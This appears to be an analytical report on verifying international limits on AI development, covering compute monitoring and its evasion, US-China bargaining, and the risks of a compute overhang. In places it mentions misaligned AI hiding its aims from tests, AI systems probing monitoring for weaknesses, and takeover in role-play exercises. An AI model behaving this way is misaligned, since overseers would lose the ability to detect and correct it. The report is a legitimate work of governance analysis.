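If 1% of the computations a company recorded for a training run were false, inspectors who repeated 300 of them, chosen at random, would catch the company about 95% of the time, however long the run was. Researchers have not yet produced a version of this method that is both efficient and provably secure. Inspectors would also have to account for all of each chip's working time, because they cannot repeat a computation that the company left out of its records.

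### Features built into chips

Chips might eventually be able to meter their own use. An H100 already has counters that track its operations, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and a hostile owner could easily tamper with them. A secure meter would need new hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, and another four years for the new chips to become widespread. If work started now, they would become widespread some time between 2032 and 2034. The same timeline applies to most proposals for off-switches.

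Location checks could come sooner. A trusted server sends a chip a coded question and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers after t seconds can be no farther away than

d = ct / 2

where c is the speed of light. A reply within ten milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres, which is enough to show that a chip registered in Texas has not moved to Shanghai. Several dozen servers might be enough for the whole world, at a cost of less than $1 million over several years.

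Monitoring features built into chips do little to find chips that are already missing. Scher and colleagues note that an owner could decline to install the necessary software, and that inspectors who don't know where a chip is cannot prevent this. They propose starting with inspectors who have continuous physical access, then developing tamper-resistant features to reduce the number of inspections needed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that the features need not be impossible to break, because it may be enough for tampering to leave evidence, as in the IAEA's nuclear monitoring.

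### People who know

Research leaves fewer physical traces than a data centre, so detecting breaches of a research ban would depend largely on interviews, whistleblowers and spies. Scher and Thiergart rate the use of such sources as highly feasible, and think governments could have them in place within a year. Inspectors might also find indirect evidence. If a company applied to train a permitted medical model with an unfamiliar and unusually efficient method, someone would presumably have done research to develop it.

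A covert project is harder to hide when more people know about it. Suppose 200 people know, and each has an independent 1% chance of revealing it in a given year. The chance that at least one does so that year is 87%. With 20 people, it is only 18%. Assuming independence makes leaks look more likely than they are, because a government would choose loyal staff and could threaten all of them at once. A project that uses AI to do its research would also be harder to detect, because fewer people could reveal it.

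Officials still have to decide what the evidence means, such as whether missing compute is an accounting error or part of a covert project. Algorism, a project that promotes standards of conduct for people and AI, makes this criticism of Plan A. In many of the hypothetical failures Plan A describes, the monitoring works but people explain the warning away. Ordinary delays could be used to explain missing compute. Epoch AI estimates that companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 but were operating only about 16 million, partly because chips take weeks or months to install. A 1% discrepancy would be easy to miss within that 20% gap.

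| Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and customs records | In use | Resale and smuggling |
| Chip registry | Near term | Chips sold before it starts |
| Satellite images and power records | In use for large sites | Small or concealed sites |
| Physical inspection | Usable now | Needs many people and foreign access |
| Software that recognises training | Works with cooperative operators | Untested against deliberate deception |
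| Location checks by signal delay | Near term | Owners must take part |
| Repeating parts of a training run | Research | Covers only declared work |
| Secure meters and off-switches | Research | Years before most chips have them |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Usable now | Small, loyal teams |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concludes that the hardware mechanisms a treaty most needs are the least mature, while AI Frontiers argues that people with access can check compliance today. The disagreement is mostly about secrecy. Governments can supervise known sites without the unfinished devices if they let foreign inspectors read nearly everything. Otherwise, an agreement that lets companies keep training may have to wait for the technology. Under a halt, governments can take the cruder step of switching off any chips they can't check.

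### What Plan A's numbers rest on

Plan A is optimistic that breaches could be detected. The interview by Rodriguez and Cox gives Plan A's estimate that about 99% of AI-relevant compute is in large data centres that governments could declare. The first monitoring equipment would cost several billion dollars and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre.

Public data make the 99% figure plausible but do not establish it. According to Epoch AI, five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, and companies of that size have good reasons to build large sites. But in the July 2026 count, the sites that outside researchers had located held only 27%. The 99% is also the amount that governments could declare, and they may declare less. Even if the figure is right, the remaining 1% could be a great many chips.

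The cost estimate is for equipment that does not yet exist. It would come to between $7 million and $70 million for the $7 billion of hardware in xAI's Colossus. Even if the true figure were five times higher, it would be small compared with the cost of the chips, so expense is unlikely to prevent verification. Governments and companies probably care more about the loss of secrecy.

### What would weaken detection

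Chips become harder to trace as they spread. The longer a registry is delayed, the more chips inspectors would later have to find, some of them held by small companies that may close or sell their equipment. Scher and colleagues do not think registering only new chips would be enough, because the old ones would remain unmonitored.

The checks could also become less informative as developers change how they improve their models. Much of the computing in reinforcement learning is running the model on practice tasks, so it looks like inference. Developers can also get better answers from a finished model by letting it compute for longer. A cap on large training runs doesn't cover some of these gains, and software trained to recognise the old pattern of training may miss the new one. Inspectors who can read a company's code and experiment records would have much less trouble, which strengthens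 AI Frontiers' case for human access.

Training across several sites would help a covert project avoid using one conspicuous building. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread over several continents, using ordinary internet connections. These models are far smaller than frontier models. Spreading the work can also be expensive. Asterisk calculated in 2023 that training GPT-3 in a month would take about 10,000 laptops costing $24 million, compared with less than $1 million for the same training on proper chips. A state might accept the expense if secrecy mattered enough.

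More efficient algorithms are probably the most serious threat to detection, because they let people do more with a site too small to notice. At the speed assumed throughout, a site with 10,000 H100s, the smallest that satellites reliably detect, could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in ninety days. That is roughly a thirtieth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold a year, then in a little over three years the same site could train a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra in ninety days.

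In the AI Futures Project's discussion of Plan A, one reader argues that researchers will probably discover a method so efficient that it produces superhuman AI on modest hardware, in which case watching large data centres would not be enough. Another doubts that a small laboratory could do this, arguing that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute. If the second reader is right, restricting compute also slows the progress that would make the restrictions obsolete. Neither reader offers enough evidence to settle the matter.

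### What a hidden 1% could do

If inspectors found all but 1% of the world's AI compute, about 480,000 H100-equivalents would remain hidden. This estimate starts from Epoch AI's total of about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Its *Data Insights* reports that capacity has grown 2.6-fold in a year, and eleven months of growth at that rate gives about 48 million, close to the 44 million implied by the July count of large sites.

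The table is based on the assumption that one government holds all the chips, that they work together as a single cluster, and that each performs 10¹⁵ operations a second at 40% of its peak. It also shows the results if inspectors missed less. The power figures use the rate for H100s, and newer chips would need less power.

| Hidden share | H100-equivalents | Power | Time to match GPT-6 Astra's estimated training compute |
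|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 480,000 | About 620 megawatts | 8 weeks |
| 0.1% | 48,000 | About 62 megawatts | 19 months |
| 0.01% | 4,800 | About 6 megawatts | 16 years |

A project with 1% would pass MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in under an hour and a half. It would have more compute than OpenAI had in 2024 (386,000 H100-equivalents, by Epoch AI's estimate) but much less than OpenAI had in 2025 (1.7 million). Epoch AI's estimate of what an American national project could achieve used more generous assumptions, under which the same chips would do about three times as much computation. But a successful training run also takes skilled people and many smaller experiments, so matching GPT-6 Astra's compute would not guarantee matching its abilities.

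A cluster of 480,000 H100-equivalents would be hard to hide in one place, since it would be larger than the biggest AI data centre in the world in June 2025, which Epoch AI puts at 300,000. Its owner could divide it among 48 sites of 10,000, but each site would give inspectors another chance to discover the project. If they had an independent 10% chance of finding each site, they would have a more than 99% chance of finding at least one. With 480 sites of 1,000 and a 1% chance for each, the result would be almost the same. The chances would not be fully independent, because a method of concealment that worked at one site might work at all of them. Even so, dividing a large project would hide it less well than the difficulty of finding any one small site suggests.

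Hiding 1% therefore looks difficult for a cheater, and hiding 0.1% looks more realistic. How much either amount matters depends on what everyone else does. Under Plan A, the declared companies keep improving their models and adding chips. If declared compute grew 2.6-fold a year and the covert project got no more chips, its share would fall from 1% to about 0.15% in two years. Kokotajlo's team expects such a project to fall behind.

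Under a halt, the declared companies stop advancing, so a covert project does not have to keep up with them. With 0.1% of today's compute, it could reach the present frontier in 19 months and then pass it, even if everyone else had far more chips. Scher and colleagues therefore focus on the absolute number of hidden chips rather than their share of the total. A halt is easier to verify than a slowdown at sites inspectors can enter, but far fewer undiscovered sites are enough to undermine it.

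## Whether rival states and companies would join and stay

Inspections can make an agreement easier to trust, but each government still has to prefer the agreement to racing. Its preference depends on what it expects to gain from racing and how dangerous it thinks the race is.

### How fear changes the incentives

Suppose two states can each limit their AI development or race. If both limit it, each scores 3 points. If only one races, it gains a lasting advantage worth 4 points and the other gets nothing. If both race, they spend heavily without getting ahead, and each scores 1. Whatever its rival does, a state scores one point more by racing, so both race, although both would be better off if neither did. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

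Now suppose that if one or both states race, there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe that would take 20 points from each. This lowers each state's average score by two points in every outcome where either races.

| Outcome | No shared catastrophe | 10% chance of shared catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Both limit | 3 each | 3 each |
| One races alone | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 2 for the racer, −2 for the other |
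| Both race | 1 each | −1 each |

If its rival limits, a state now gets 3 by limiting and only 2 by racing. If its rival races, it still does better by racing, which gets it −1 instead of −2. So each state will limit if it is sure that the other will. This is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt.

How sure a state has to be depends on the danger. Let s be the probability that the rival limits, p the chance of catastrophe if anyone races, L the loss from the catastrophe, and g what a state gains by racing, which is one point here. Limiting is the better choice if

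s × p × L > g

With the numbers above, a state should limit if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. If the chance of catastrophe were 20%, the rival would only need to be more than 25% likely to limit. If it were 4%, the state would race even if it were certain its rival would stop.

Inspections can raise s, but they won't persuade a government to take part if it thinks p is close to zero. Both governments have to be worried enough, so an agreement depends on the less worried one.

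The model leaves out the risk that a second racer might add. If a second racer raised the chance of catastrophe from 10% to more than 15%, for example because both would skip safety tests, a state would do better to stop even if its rival didn't. The model also leaves out that the gain from racing may grow as superintelligence gets closer. The MIRI Technical Governance Team warns in an essay that a state might rush to build superintelligence if it thought nobody could stop it in time. Other states might then abandon the agreement and race too.

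### What the leader and the follower want

The United States has most of the chips and the leading companies, so it would usually have more to give up than China.

| Arrangement | What the United States would give up | What China would gain |
|---|---|---|
| American-led monopoly | Some votes and profits, to its partners | Profits and some access, but no vote at first |
| International body that holds the chips | Control of most of its compute | A larger share of the world's compute |
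| Halt | The chance to extend its lead | An end to falling further behind |
| Slowdown with published methods | Much of its lead | American methods and time to catch up |
| Shared safety research | Very little | Better safety tools |

A halt like MIRI's would leave everyone running the models they already had. An American president could present this as preserving America's lead, but Chinese negotiators would ask what China would get for staying second. Under Plan A, published methods and a shared ceiling would let Chinese companies catch up, so the plan should appeal more to Beijing than to Washington.

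An American-led monopoly would have to rely on promises, such as those of profits and respect for sovereignty that MacAskill's plan makes to non-members. China would have to give up its own frontier models before the United States had to keep its promises, and by then the United States might be strong enough to break them safely.

The size of the American lead also affects the bargaining. If it is about six months, as Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025, a pause by the United States alone gains little time, and Chinese participation is worth making concessions for. A six-month lead is also not much to give up, unless an intelligence explosion happens within those months.

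Some agreements would require both sides to give up so little that they might sign even without much fear or trust. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes the September essay in which Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, ranked possible deals with authoritarian governments by difficulty. He thought a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, was the most feasible. He considered joint standards for testing models before release harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself harder still. He argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice relatively little strategic advantage, and compared this to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each country its deterrent.

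### What nuclear diplomacy shows

The Baruch Plan failed partly because the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, and the Soviet Union wanted the same steps in opposite orders. In June 1946 the United States proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities, starting with the uranium mines. No state could veto the punishment of a violator, and the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, within three months of a treaty taking effect, and insisted on keeping its veto. It abstained when the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan that December, and the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

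AI negotiators would face a similar dispute. The United States would want inspectors in Chinese data centres before it slowed down, and China might want the United States to slow down first. The gap between the two sides is smaller than in 1946, however, because China already has capable models and so does not face an American monopoly. The Baruch Plan's failure is also weak evidence about what is possible now, because Stalin already had a bomb programme and spies inside the American one.

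The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, has done much better at getting states to join, and about 190 have. States without nuclear weapons accept inspections and promise not to acquire the weapons. In return, they get help with civilian nuclear power and a promise from the five recognised nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but today nine have it. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, while North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

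The inspections worked less well at first. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq, a member, had been running a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had visited for years. They had mainly checked the materials Iraq declared. A 1997 protocol gave inspectors wider access in countries that accepted it.

The essay by MIRI's governance team sets the adherence achieved by the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a minimum, but its argument requires much more. Four countries are outside that treaty, a failure that is tolerable for nuclear weapons but would not be for superintelligence if MIRI is right that one careless project could kill everyone.

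The strategic arms treaties are more relevant to whether two rivals would stay in an agreement. New START, the last of them, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. After Russia suspended the treaty in 2023, both governments said they would still respect its main limits until it expired in February 2026. So a limit can outlast the inspections and some of the trust behind it, at least when a small breach gains little, as in this case, where 50 extra warheads would hardly have made either country safer.

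### How chips differ from weapons

A secret lead in AI could be worth far more than fifty extra warheads, because a better model can help build the next one. A government might therefore leave an agreement at the first sign of cheating instead of waiting for proof. Limits on AI would also be more expensive to keep than limits on missiles, because a cluster of chips can earn money every day and a missile earns nothing. Companies that own the chips will lobby to use them. One expert cited in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks slowing the AI race could be even harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear treaties.

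Two other differences between AI and nuclear weapons make agreement easier. Unlike an atomic bomb, a misaligned AI system could choose its own targets and harm the country that built it, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. And chips wear out or become obsolete within years, so a state outside an agreement has to keep buying new ones from a handful of suppliers. North Korea could make plutonium in its own small reactor, but it has no prospect of making a leading AI chip.

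### A coalition without everyone

MIRI's governance team uses that last difference to argue that a halt needs the United States, China, and the places that dominate parts of the supply chain, such as Taiwan and the Netherlands, but not every country. If they all joined, the team argues, it would be virtually impossible for anyone outside to produce state-of-the-art AI hardware.

The coalition would offer other states access to its supervised computing clusters for useful work, and wealthier members would help poorer ones with the costs. States that stayed out could buy neither chips nor the machines to make them, and members would ban imports of their AI services. The import ban would also protect members' companies, which might otherwise lose business to foreign competitors not bound by safety rules.

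Even so, the founding members could not ignore other countries. The United States and China have received about 82% of the AI compute delivered since 2022. If today's chips are split the same way, other countries have about 8 million H100-equivalents, enough for more than 25 simultaneous training runs of 300,000 chips each. MIRI's team accepts that countries with very large numbers of chips would have to join, and expects most to do so because they depend on trade with the United States or China. It suggests sanctions and visa bans for reluctant countries.

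Countries outside the agreement could undermine it even if they had few chips. A member might secretly move its research to one of them, or its best researchers might emigrate. The agreement would therefore forbid members' citizens and companies from assisting banned research anywhere in the world. Researchers who went abroad to do such work would risk arrest, and the coalition would fund safer work for former AI developers to make them more expensive to hire. Even if these measures discouraged most researchers, a determined state would need to recruit only a few.

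According to the essay, a state with little compute would need many years of research to overcome the coalition's advantage. MIRI's own paper on algorithmic progress gives some reason to doubt this. Its lower estimate is a sixteenfold improvement each year, and at that rate a model that takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train today would take about 10²⁴ after two and a half years. That estimate comes from a period when thousands of researchers worked openly with plenty of chips, so progress should be slower under a halt, but it is hard to guess by how much.

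Members might also leave. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only three months' notice, whereas MIRI's agreement would give a departing state twelve months, during which it would have to help disable its large clusters. A small state might comply, but the United States or China would have no reason to if it left to race for more advanced AI, and the other members would then have to decide whether to use force.

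### Have chip controls made agreement harder?

The United States already restricts China's access to chips without China's consent. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay from mid-2025, argues that this has made cooperation on safety much harder. The United States imposed sweeping export controls in October 2022 and also stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025. China retaliated by restricting exports of critical minerals and rare earths. According to the essay, American officials now believe that whichever country builds AGI first will gain a decisive advantage, and officials in Beijing know they believe this. If Beijing thought that American companies were close to AGI, that might prompt it to act against Taiwan, where their chips are made.

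The controls also gave China a stronger reason to build its own chip industry. The essay points to Huawei's efforts to rebuild the supply chain inside China and to DeepSeek's success in training advanced models despite the restrictions. It reports that even Google's former head, Eric Schmidt, more or less admits that the controls sped up Chinese progress.

The argument about mistrust is plausible, but the essay overstates the effect. It claims that American policy would prevent progress on international safety rules, yet the United States and China agreed to a formal dialogue on AI in 2026 with the controls still in place. China had also made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal years before 2022, so the controls explain only part of its effort. The controls also haven't stopped the American share of new compute from rising.

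In the long term, the controls could still seriously weaken an agreement. MIRI's coalition could deny chips to outsiders because so few places make them. If China built a complete supply chain of its own, it could leave an agreement without losing access to new chips, or sell them to countries that never joined. The controls therefore give the United States a larger lead now but may weaken its hold over the supply of chips later. The United States could also offer to relax the controls in return for concessions. The Cairo Review's essay suggests building confidence by relaxing them for chips used for inference, although many of those chips can also train models.

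American officials have so far kept AI safety talks separate from export controls. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in September, in talks that excluded export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Two months later, CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed new American curbs on AI chips among the threats to the two countries' improved relations.

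### Where governments stood in late 2026

Within a day, President Trump rejected the September calls for a slowdown. MPR News' *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports that he called the warnings exaggerated and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium because he thought China would overtake the United States. On 14 September Trump added that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026).

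In the model, Johnson's objection is about s, the chance that China would also stop, and inspections could in principle address it. Trump's objection is about the danger, p, and the prize, g. A president who thinks the danger is small and the prize enormous would race even if the rival were certain to stop.

The Chinese foreign ministry was also dismissive at first. In Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026), ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded to the American executives by criticising fear-mongering and "vicious competition". A day later Guo sounded more worried. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) quotes him calling for prompt safeguards to stop AI "from getting out of control". He wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI and said that no country or company could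 solve the problem alone. His position is hard to reconcile with MIRI's two-member council, and even harder to reconcile with an American-led monopoly.

The two governments made a more modest agreement when Trump and Xi Jinping met at the White House later that month, setting up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody had explained which incidents would count or what each side would have to disclose. The White House also said that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese text quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) still uses the term AI.

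Before the presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said the dialogue would cover ways of testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The dialogue includes no commitment to slow down, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). In Shenzhen, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xi's 2024 agreement with President Biden had covered only the use of nuclear weapons.

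The strongest Chinese warning came that month from *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. Its essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* said that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. A party journal would be unlikely to print this if the leadership considered the subject absurd, but the essay doesn't commit China to anything.

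China's calls for coordination are also hard to interpret because a country that is behind in AI would want the leader to slow down whether it feared the technology or only wanted to catch up. While the United States refuses to negotiate limits, China can call for safety without giving anything up. An offer to admit foreign inspectors to Chinese data centres would be much better evidence that China fears AI, because it would have to concede something.

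Britain is trying to get agreement on principles first. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain would try to conclude during its presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
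- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

None of the compact's four parts limits compute or the pace of development, so a government could accept them all and keep racing. That should make the compact easier to sign. The G20 includes the United States and China, but not Taiwan, which makes most of the leading chips. The independent checks may be the compact's most useful part for a later agreement, if they give rivals experience of having outsiders examine their companies.

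### What companies stand to lose

Companies face much the same game as states, but they have less to lose from a disaster. A catastrophe that cost the public trillions could cost a company's shareholders no more than the value of their shares. L in the formula is therefore lower for the company than for the country, and investors may still expect to profit from a race that the public considers reckless. Executives and their families would also suffer in a catastrophe, which may be one reason some executives are asking for limits.

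The financial pressure was unusually strong in 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing stock market listings that could break records, though Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September that his company would wait until at least 2027 because of safety concerns. A company that slows down just before selling shares has to explain why its growth may slow too.

David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science and technology advisers, told the executives to "go ahead" and slow down, and to stop pretending they needed anyone's permission. He also suspected them of self-interest, because a damaging cyberattack by their models could expose them to huge legal claims. If he is right about the claims, companies already have a legal reason for caution, and stricter liability would strengthen it. But liability works only if courts still function after the harm and the company is still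 solvent.

His advice is legally correct, but it ignores what happens to a company that stops alone. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral pledge to pause because it was worried about competitors. Its more recent promise to admit outside evaluators, whatever its competitors do, is much easier to keep. Companies seem willing to make small sacrifices alone but want others to join them in larger ones.

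A national law would bind all American companies at once, which would solve the problem among them but leave Chinese companies free to continue, as Johnson objects. Lifland and colleagues partly answer this objection by arguing that Chinese companies would slow down too, because they copy American models. That argument would be most convincing while the Americans were still ahead. As the Chinese companies caught up, they would have less to copy and would have to decide for themselves whether to go on.

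## Whether delay would make advanced AI safer

If the main rivals joined an agreement and kept to it for ten years, they would delay superintelligence by ten years, but it would be safer only if people used the time well. Supporters of a halt and supporters of a slowdown disagree about what that requires, especially whether it requires stronger AI.

### What the time is for

Some people think alignment is mainly a problem of understanding, which more powerful models would do little to solve. In the AI Futures Project's discussion of Plan A, one reader cites MIRI, Steven Byrnes and John Wentworth, whose research has almost no use for large amounts of compute and, the reader expects, won't need them for a few more decades. If so, extra chips mainly help the companies racing to build advanced AI. Another reader suspects that people may be further from understanding alignment than the ancient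 Greeks were from landing on the moon. They would use a long halt to raise human intelligence, ideally by three standard deviations (45 IQ points), and leave the hardest decisions to smarter future people.

One of Plan A's authors replied that such a change was almost impossible within thirty years and very unlikely within sixty, and that some enhanced people might build superintelligence faster. The author thinks a few decades could help in less dramatic ways, such as through better public debate, reliable lie detectors, or a rule that developers must prove their systems safe.

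Supporters of a slowdown, by contrast, want stronger systems to study and to help with safety research. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo adds that a reliable alignment method might need ten times as much compute as an unreliable one, and that developers would need time to build the extra capacity.

Kokotajlo's team has run about a hundred role-playing exercises on the development of superintelligence, and about ten of them began with an agreement like Plan A. These went much better on average, but in roughly two of them the players restricted compute for AI development without monitoring how developers used it. Few people could work with the AI systems, and after several years alignment had hardly advanced. A new administration then removed the limits, and misaligned AI took over. The exercises illustrate how a delay could be wasted,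 but they are weak evidence that it would be, because the outcomes depended on what the players and organisers already believed.

A twenty-year halt gives researchers twice as long as a ten-year slowdown, but the slowdown produces more alignment research if stronger AI makes researchers more than twice as productive on average. Such a gain seems easy to achieve for writing code and running experiments. It is much less certain for noticing that a whole approach is mistaken, which is where Soares of MIRI expects people working with AI to fail. People might also ignore good advice from AI. In one of the exercises, the AI systems at several companies warned everyone that they probably couldn't align their successors, and the players acting as chief executives told the systems to go faster.

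### Evidence from current models

Evaluations of current models show how much safety research remains to be done. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It also argues that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model were misaligned only in some situations.

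Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that their methods would have detected a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but redacted nothing.

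If people are safe mainly because models are still limited, each more capable model makes them less safe, which is a good reason for some kind of delay. Researchers who can't rule out misalignment in the models they already have also have enough to study without stronger ones, which helps the case for a halt. But one limitation Anthropic lists for its argument is that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Methods that work on today's models might then fail on their successors, and researchers might find this out only by building one.

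Results on AI doing AI research, such as the acceleration METR found at Anthropic, help indicate how much help researchers could expect from AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) found that the models of mid-July posed a low catastrophic risk from this kind of automation but had plausibly crossed the threshold meant to give early warning of it. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes Sol carrying out the later stages of Luna's training from fairly vague instructions. It also reports Anthropic's statement that Claude can handle the incremental work between major changes of approach, with people making only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. Anthropic added that no AI system could yet design its own successor without human help.

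AI agents have done less well at open-ended research. CRUX, a Princeton project, gave agents two research questions that people had already studied but not yet published on (MINT Research, *Evaluations and Measurement*, 2026). The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both resulting papers.

AI therefore seems most useful where a computer can score the result, as it often can when the aim is a more capable model. Alignment research offers fewer such scores, because a model that hides its aims will pass the tests. Without restrictions, AI will probably speed up capabilities research more than alignment research, and the gap between them will grow. This is an argument for delay, but not for any particular kind. Two rejected papers are weak evidence of what the models of 2028 could do, and none of these results measures how much AI speeds up alignment research.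 They also can't show whether people working without stronger AI would solve alignment in twenty years, or at all.

### How unused compute makes a breakdown worse

A delay can also leave the world in more danger than before if the agreement fails. Plan A holds back new algorithms from about 2030 while companies keep building data centres. This creates a compute overhang, unused capacity that would allow a sudden jump in capabilities if someone lifted or broke the limits. Tom Davidson, in his July 2026 critique for Forethought, compares the new data centres to dry tinder stacked inside a city with a fire at its gates.

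In Plan A's scenario, the world's compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold rise in compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If an explosion would have taken one year with the compute of 2030, then with C times as much it would take, in days,

D = 365 / a^(log₁₀ C)

where a is the speed-up from each tenfold rise. A hundredfold rise is two tenfold rises, so the explosion would go 5 × 5 = 25 times faster. A ten-thousandfold rise would make it 625 times faster, which Davidson rounds to 600. The table includes two lower values of a for comparison.

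| Speed-up from each tenfold rise in compute | Length of the explosion in 2033 (100 times the compute) | Length in 2040 (10,000 times the compute) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times (AI Futures Project's estimate) | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 3 times | 41 days | 4.5 days |
| 2 times | 3 months | 23 days |

These figures rest on several uncertain estimates, including the starting assumption that the explosion would have taken a year. Another is the growth in compute, which the AI Futures Project puts at 0.7 orders of magnitude (about fivefold) a year until 2033 and 0.1–0.3 a year from 2034 to 2040. Davidson uses the middle of the later range. With the ends of that range, the explosion in 2040 would last from about five hours to a day and a half. The assumption that each tenfold rise in compute makes the explosion five times shorter matters more, and the calculation applies it to four such rises, far beyond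 any experience.

A reader of Forethought's essay objects that some research takes time however many chips are available, such as a trial that needs a week to produce results. Suppose that 5% of a year's work, about 18 days, cannot be sped up. If everything else went 625 times faster, the explosion would take 19 days instead of 14 hours. In 2033 it would take 32 days instead of 15. Kokotajlo gives a similar illustration in the interview, in which what would take a year in 2029 would take perhaps a month in 2033. A month would give governments some chance to react, but very little time to test anything.

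Algorithms would also accumulate, because companies could keep inventing and publishing methods that the governments judged too dangerous to use. A country that broke the deal could then adopt them all at once. By then, more companies and countries would also have enough chips for an intelligence explosion. Davidson fears that each government would be tempted to cheat first, because a rival that cheated first might have superintelligence within a week.

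How much this matters depends on how dangerous the world would be without Plan A. If an unrestricted intelligence explosion is 99% likely to kill everyone, making it a hundred times faster adds little risk. But suppose that without Plan A, a shortage of compute would have prevented the explosion, and the risk of extinction would have been only 10%. Plan A would then supply the missing compute, and if the plan broke down, it could cause the disaster it was meant to prevent.

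A halt has the same problem if chip factories keep running. If the world's compute kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would be about 120 times larger after a five-year halt, slightly more than Plan A's increase by 2033. MIRI's agreement would let its council limit chip production, which would make a sudden end to the halt less dangerous.

### Destroying the data centres if the deal fails

Plan A's remedy is mutually assured compute destruction, in which the United States and China can each disable the data centres the other has built since the deal. The new chips would stop working unless they regularly received coded messages from the rival government. The data centres would also be in places where the rival could easily seize them, such as Mongolia for American ones and Canada for Chinese ones. Kokotajlo expects staff facing capture to destroy their own chips. If the scheme worked and the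 deal broke down, both countries would return to roughly the compute they had before the deal, with much less bloodshed than a missile strike on data centres outside Washington would cause.

Kokotajlo suggests using both a coded off-switch and data centres hosted abroad, because people distrust the two methods for opposite reasons. The off-switch might have a hidden flaw, while a president might refuse to put American data centres in Mongolia. If Canada or Mongolia declined, the countries placing their data centres abroad could look for other hosts, which would gain money and some influence over AI.

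Davidson doubts that governments would detect a breach in time. If an intelligence explosion takes days, an inspection that finds it after several days comes too late. The offender might also copy the weights and new algorithms to a safe place before losing its data centres, and would then have a large lead in the race to rebuild. It could also use millions of expert-level AI systems to look for weaknesses in the monitoring. Davidson would require AI systems worldwide to refuse such work.

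Kokotajlo answers that Plan A's public research records would appear as the work happened, whereas a monthly auditor would leave a company four weeks in which to cheat. Publication would certainly shorten the time between a suspicious experiment and its discovery. It would do less against a government that first learned how to falsify the records, which is what worries Davidson.

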